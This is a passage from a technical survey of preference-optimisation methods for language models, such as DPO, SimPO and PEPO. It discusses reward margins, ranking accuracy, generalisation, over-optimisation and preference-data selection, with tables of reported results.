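A developer can easily widen the margin on the training pairs by lowering $\beta$, training for longer or raising the target in the loss. This may or may not help on new data, depending on whether the model is tested on ordering held-out pairs from the same source, ordering pairs from other sources, or writing good answers.

### Ordering held-out pairs

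In 2024, Chen and colleagues compared the ranking accuracy of four public chat models with the best that DPO or RLHF could achieve in theory. That ideal can be below 100%, because the reference policy's bias can outweigh the annotators' preference. When 80% of annotators prefer one response and $\beta=0.1$, even the ideal model ranks the pair wrongly if the reference policy's log-probability is more than 13.9 higher for the rejected response than for the preferred one. The table gives the percentage of pairs in AlpacaFarm's validation set that each model ranked correctly. The ideal figures are medians over a range of $\beta$.

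| | Total log-probability | Ideal | Log-probability per token | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42 | 99 | 54 | 98 |
| Tülu 2 7B DPO | 42 | 99 | 53 | 97 |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40 | 93 | 54 | 73 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40 | 99 | 53 | 97 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the ideal assumes perfect training on these pairs, and the public models were probably trained on different ones. Chen and colleagues therefore also trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF and tracked 1,000 of its training pairs. The loss fell and the implicit margins grew. But when the validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. Most of the growth in the margin came from pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the validation loss had started to rise. The results for GPT-2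 and Llama 2 7B were similar.

The pairs that were hardest to reverse had much longer responses than the easy ones. This fits the earlier account of the reference policy as a hidden threshold.

More recent methods have raised ranking accuracy only a little on difficult pairs. *AMaPO* (2025) tested several of them on RM-Bench, a benchmark that separates response quality from style. The chosen response has the better style in easy pairs, the same style in normal pairs and the worse style in hard pairs. AMaPO and α-DPO both use a margin that varies by pair. The results below are for Mistral 7B after SFT and preference training on UltraFeedback. The last column gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores.

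| | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.8 | 58.7 | 18.7 | 55.8 | 15.1 |
| SimPO | 86.3 | 58.7 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 21.5 |
| α-DPO | 86.6 | 62.7 | 25.0 | 58.4 | 17.2 |
| AMaPO | 86.4 | 62.5 | 25.4 | 58.1 | 24.3 |

All four models did worse on the hard pairs than the 50% expected from random guessing, so they mostly followed style. The best method also differs between the last two columns. α-DPO has the highest average accuracy, but its AlpacaEval 2 score is 4.3 points below SimPO's.

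### Ordering pairs from other sources

DPO's implicit reward loses more accuracy than a separate reward model when the test pairs come from a different data set than the training pairs. Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of model on one of three data sets and tested them on five others, using three base models and three random seeds. On new pairs from the training data set, the separate reward model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On pairs from the other data sets, it was more accurate in over 90%.

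This weakness also affected generated answers when the implicit reward supplied new training labels. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with DPO, which raised its length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 5.9 to 10.1. They then trained it for two more rounds on its own new responses. The score reached 13.9 with labels from the separate reward model and 11.1 with labels from the implicit reward.

Razin and colleagues made a similar comparison with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each one both as an implicit and as an explicit reward model, on either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. The margins in this table are absolute differences between two rewards, divided by the standard deviation of the model's rewards to remove differences in scale.

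| Training data | Test pairs | Accuracy, explicit | Accuracy, implicit | Margin, explicit | Margin, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2 | 64.6 | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1 | 97.2 | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| | Other mathematics pairs | 98.8 | 51.5 | 1.67 | 1.04 |
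| | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The explicit models had wider margins in every row, including the third, where they were ten points less accurate. An absolute margin measures how far apart a model scores two responses, whether or not it ranks them correctly.

The implicit models depend on particular tokens because of how they compute a reward. Suppose only the last layer learns, and a model answers a question with "Yes" 40% of the time, "Sure" 30%, "No" 20% and "Never" 10%. A DPO step on a pair where "Yes" is preferred to "No" might raise the logit of "Yes" by 0.1 and lower that of "No" by 0.1. The logits of "Sure" and "Never" do not change, but the probabilities must add up to one, so the log-probability of each falls by about 0.02. Because both fall by the same amount, the implicit margin between "Sure" and "Never" stays at zero however long this training continues.

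Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses and a fixed hidden state, an implicit reward model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%. An explicit model scores the hidden state at the end of the response, which is probably similar for "Sure" and "Yes", so training that raises the reward of "Yes" also raises that of "Sure". Under the same assumptions, the explicit model's weights approach the widest-margin direction in the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, and the model eventually ranks correctly every test pair that this direction ranks correctly. The classical account of margins therefore fits explicit reward models much better than it fits DPO.

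Training on longer responses can even lower the reward of a paraphrase, as in the earlier experiment with statements of agreement. This can happen when the paraphrase uses another likely word in a similar context.

The team tested and rejected three other explanations. The first was that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to generate good answers as well as recognise them, which the Hamiltonian-cycle experiment ruled out. The second was that implicit rewards use the hidden states at every token, while explicit ones use only the state at the end. But explicit models that used the states at every token did not show the same weakness. The third was the reference policy, but removing it from the implicit reward did not close the gap.

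Two studies disagree about whether implicit models do worse than explicit ones when the subject changes. Lin and colleagues found that a DPO model trained on summaries of Reddit posts was less accurate than an explicit model on summaries of news articles. Razin and colleagues found no such disadvantage for implicit models on mathematics and code. The shift from Reddit posts to news articles may be closer to a change of wording, since both sets of texts are summaries. Razin and colleagues' implicit models trained on UltraFeedback also did better on mathematics and code than on new UltraFeedback pairs, which suggests that the mathematics and code pairs were easier for them.

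*AMaPO* reports much higher accuracy for SimPO than for DPO on UltraFeedback prompts with responses from a different source. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, SimPO scored 93.5% and DPO 67.9%, compared with 84.5% and 79.2% respectively on ordinary test pairs. But the measure may favour SimPO, because the paper scores each method on the quantity its own loss compares, which is total log-probability for DPO and log-probability per token for SimPO. The paper treats the two measures as equivalent, which is true only if both responses have the same length.

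### Writing good answers

A model can also keep widening its margins after its answers have started to get worse. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$ each, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the data set. Under all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference policy. Tang and colleagues had seen the same pattern with their six loss curves.

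With small values of $\beta$, most of the 6.9B runs peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then declined. No pair had been repeated by that point, so memorising pairs through repetition cannot have started the decline.

<br>

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used for RLHF in 2023:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

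Here $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and then falls. It had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall.

IPO stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO at the same $\beta$, and the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. Some of this advantage may come from the scale of $\beta$, because early in training DPO behaves like IPO with a wider target margin than IPO has at the same $\beta$.

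Rafailov and colleagues found that implicit-reward accuracy and loss were both almost useless for predicting which DPO or SLiC model would write the best summaries. IPO showed a weak positive relationship between accuracy and win rate, but only because larger models did better on both. Among IPO models of the same size, there was no relationship. In DPO-PoP, the more accurate variant won fewer comparisons than the less accurate one.

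Length accounts for part of the problem. In smaller models, the length of a generated summary explained more of the variation in its implicit reward, which suggests that these models relied more on length as a sign of quality. Adding a length correction to the loss changed the win rates at a given KL divergence but did not prevent the decline.

The losses also don't determine how the probability of responses outside the data changes. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network with SFT on one short sequence, then on a single preference for that sequence over another. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences other than these two.

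Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate diverged once the model had moved far from the reference policy, while the test loss was still improving. The two measures tended to move together when the team gave the reference policy's gap more weight in DPO's loss. They suspect that pushing the margin too far damages abilities that the model acquired in pretraining. Their win rates came from 500 prompts in the training data, so the decline in win rate does not depend on the prompts being new.

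### An ensemble against over-optimisation

More recent models show the same rise and fall. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. With DPO, the win rate against the starting model rose for the first few passes over the data and then dropped considerably. Stopping training at the lowest evaluation loss did not give the best model.

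Their remedy, pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation (PEPO), splits the data into $L$ parts and trains a small set of added parameters on each. The resulting models then answer together, and a response is likely only if every model finds it reasonably likely. Suppose that two models give three responses these probabilities:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Minimum, rescaled |
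|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 50% | 50% | 83% |
| Q | 45% | 5% | 25% | 8% |
| R | 5% | 45% | 25% | 8% |

Taking the minimum makes Q and R much less likely, because only one model favours each. An accidental preference that one model picked up from its share of the data is therefore less likely to affect the answer. The full method also corrects for differences in scale between the models.

PEPO's loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(m+\lambda)$, where $m$ is the implicit margin and $\lambda$ is positive. Here $\lambda$ acts as a target margin with its sign reversed, so PEPO trains towards a narrower margin than DPO does. In the theoretical version, $\lambda$ depends on how often annotators have compared the two responses. If one response won 8 of 10 comparisons, the margin that minimises the loss is $\log 4\approx 1.39$ for DPO and 0.69 for PEPO. But the choice of $\lambda$ made little difference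 in the experiments, so PEPO's improvement probably comes from combining the models.

With two or three models in the ensemble, PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off instead of falling. Barla and colleagues also compared it with two other methods designed to prevent over-optimisation, taking each at its best point in training. These are the win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2:

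| | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| PEPO | 76.1 | 87.2 |
| χ²PO, which penalises large departures from the reference more heavily | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| DPO plus an SFT term | 69.7 | 72.4 |

PEPO has to run several sets of parameters for every answer, and it doesn't produce a single model that developers could train further. With the 7B models, larger ensembles did worse because each member was trained on less data.

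The word "provably" in the title applies to a much simpler setting, with a finite list of prompts and responses and no generalisation between them. There, PEPO competes with any policy $\pi^*$ whose answers the data cover well. The measure of coverage, averaged over prompts, is

$$C^*=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}$$

$C^*$ is 10 if $\pi^*$ always gives an answer that makes up 10% of the data, and a million if that answer makes up one in a million responses. Existing guarantees for DPO depend on the largest value for any policy, including policies that nobody would want. But the amount of data that PEPO's guarantee requires also grows with the square of the number of possible responses. That square is 10 billion even for one-token responses from a vocabulary of 100,000, so the theorem explains the idea behind the method better than the results on language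 models.

### Which pairs should a model train on?

Developers can change which pairs they train on instead of changing the loss. Several teams select pairs by margin, but they disagree about whether to prefer wide or narrow margins.

In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) select pairs with wide margins because they are concerned that wrong labels shrink what the model learns, much as disagreement among annotators lowers DPO's best margin. They combine the implicit margin with margins from external reward models to estimate the probability that each preference label is correct. In iterative DPO, which collects new responses from the model between rounds, they report an improvement of about 3% with a quarter of the new data.

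By contrast, *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends keeping the pairs with the narrowest implicit margins, as measured with a model that has already gone through preference training, on the grounds that difficult pairs carry more information. The model used for the measurement would learn little more from a pair with a wide margin, but a new model starts with the same DPO weight on every pair, including the easy ones.

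Some pairs can also be too difficult for a model to learn from. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) ranks pairs by their validation loss under DPO, discards those with the highest loss and trains on the rest from easy to difficult. In effect, this keeps the pairs with the widest margins in the right direction. Keeping 64% of the data worked best for a 3-billion-parameter model, and keeping 81% worked best for a 14-billion-parameter one. If the discarded pairs were harmful only because of wrong labels, the best share to keep should depend less on the model's size. The difference supports the paper's view that some correctly labelled pairs are beyond a small model's ability.

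*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) compares the quality gap with what the model has already learned. Its "alignment potential" is the absolute difference between an external reward model's scores, minus the model's own absolute margin. The paper uses SimPO's reward per token for the model's margin, because DPO's implicit margin is zero before training. It also rescales the two quantities so that they are comparable. Four invented pairs show how the measure works:

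| Pair | Quality gap | Model's margin | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Not yet learned | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Near tie | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Learned the wrong way round | 3.0 | -2.5 | 0.5 |

The measure gives the second pair the highest score, because its responses clearly differ and the model does not yet reflect that difference. The first and last pairs get the same score, because the formula does not account for the direction of the model's margin. But the model's margin is 5.5 away from the quality gap on the last pair and 0.5 away on the first.

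Deng and colleagues take a wide model margin as evidence that the label is right, while *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* takes it as a sign that the model has little left to learn from the pair. They therefore use the margin in opposite ways. Both interpretations can be true of the same pair, so which use works better depends on whether wrong labels or redundant pairs are the larger problem in a data set.

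### A wide gap in the data or a wide margin in the model?

The implicit margin for a pair of responses depends on the model, but the quality gap between them does not. An experiment can separate their effects by varying either the data or the training procedure while keeping the other fixed.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* varied the training data and found that results plateaued. Experiments that vary the training settings have more often found that results peak and then decline, as with $\beta$ in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments and the target margin in SimPO.

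Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *RMO*, changed both the data and the margin, and tested the changes separately. Their method, reward margin optimisation, has three parts:

- Filtering removes pairs that the starting model orders wrongly if training on the full data set makes the gap even worse. It also removes some pairs whose gap remains small.
- Batch diversification puts pairs with very different gaps into the same training batch.
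- Amplification adds a term to the loss that pushes the model to widen its margins, most strongly for pairs near the median.

Four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters were trained on 8,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, and GPT-4o compared their answers with those of the original models. Averaged over the four models, DPO's length-corrected win rate rose by 2.8 points with filtering alone, 3.1 with diversification alone and 1.6 with amplification alone. It rose by 5.6 points with all three. The individual gains are uncertain, since the standard error of each model's uncorrected win rate was about 1.75 points.

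The amplification experiment isolates the effect of the margin best, because it changes the strength of one term in the loss. As Ru and colleagues raised that strength from 0 to 3 on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, the margins widened and accuracy on preference pairs improved, but the win rate peaked at 2 and then fell. They suspect that a strong amplification term overwhelms DPO's own loss.

The theoretical argument for widening the margin is less convincing. It relies on a result by Razin and colleagues that a reward model with more varied rewards can make reinforcement learning easier. For two equally likely responses, the variance of the reward is a quarter of the squared margin, so a wider margin means more variance. But Razin and colleagues' result concerns a reward model whose scores are used to train another policy. In DPO, the implicit reward comes from the policy itself, and no later reinforcement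 learning stage uses it.

The other two parts do not cleanly measure the effect of data quality either, because they use the model's own log-probability gaps. In randomly assembled batches for Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, these gaps had a standard deviation of about 142, much of which probably reflects differences in length. Diversification increased the variance by only 8%, so its effect on the win rate is surprisingly large. The published formula for removing small gaps actually keeps them and discards large ones. This is probably a sign error, since the reported filtering rates fit the description in the text.

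*AMaPO*'s results suggest that the benefit of scaling the margin for each pair depends on the starting model. Removing the scaling steps lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score of Llama 3 8B Base from 26.3 to 20.7. The same change raised the score of Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preferences, from 46.1 to 47.2.
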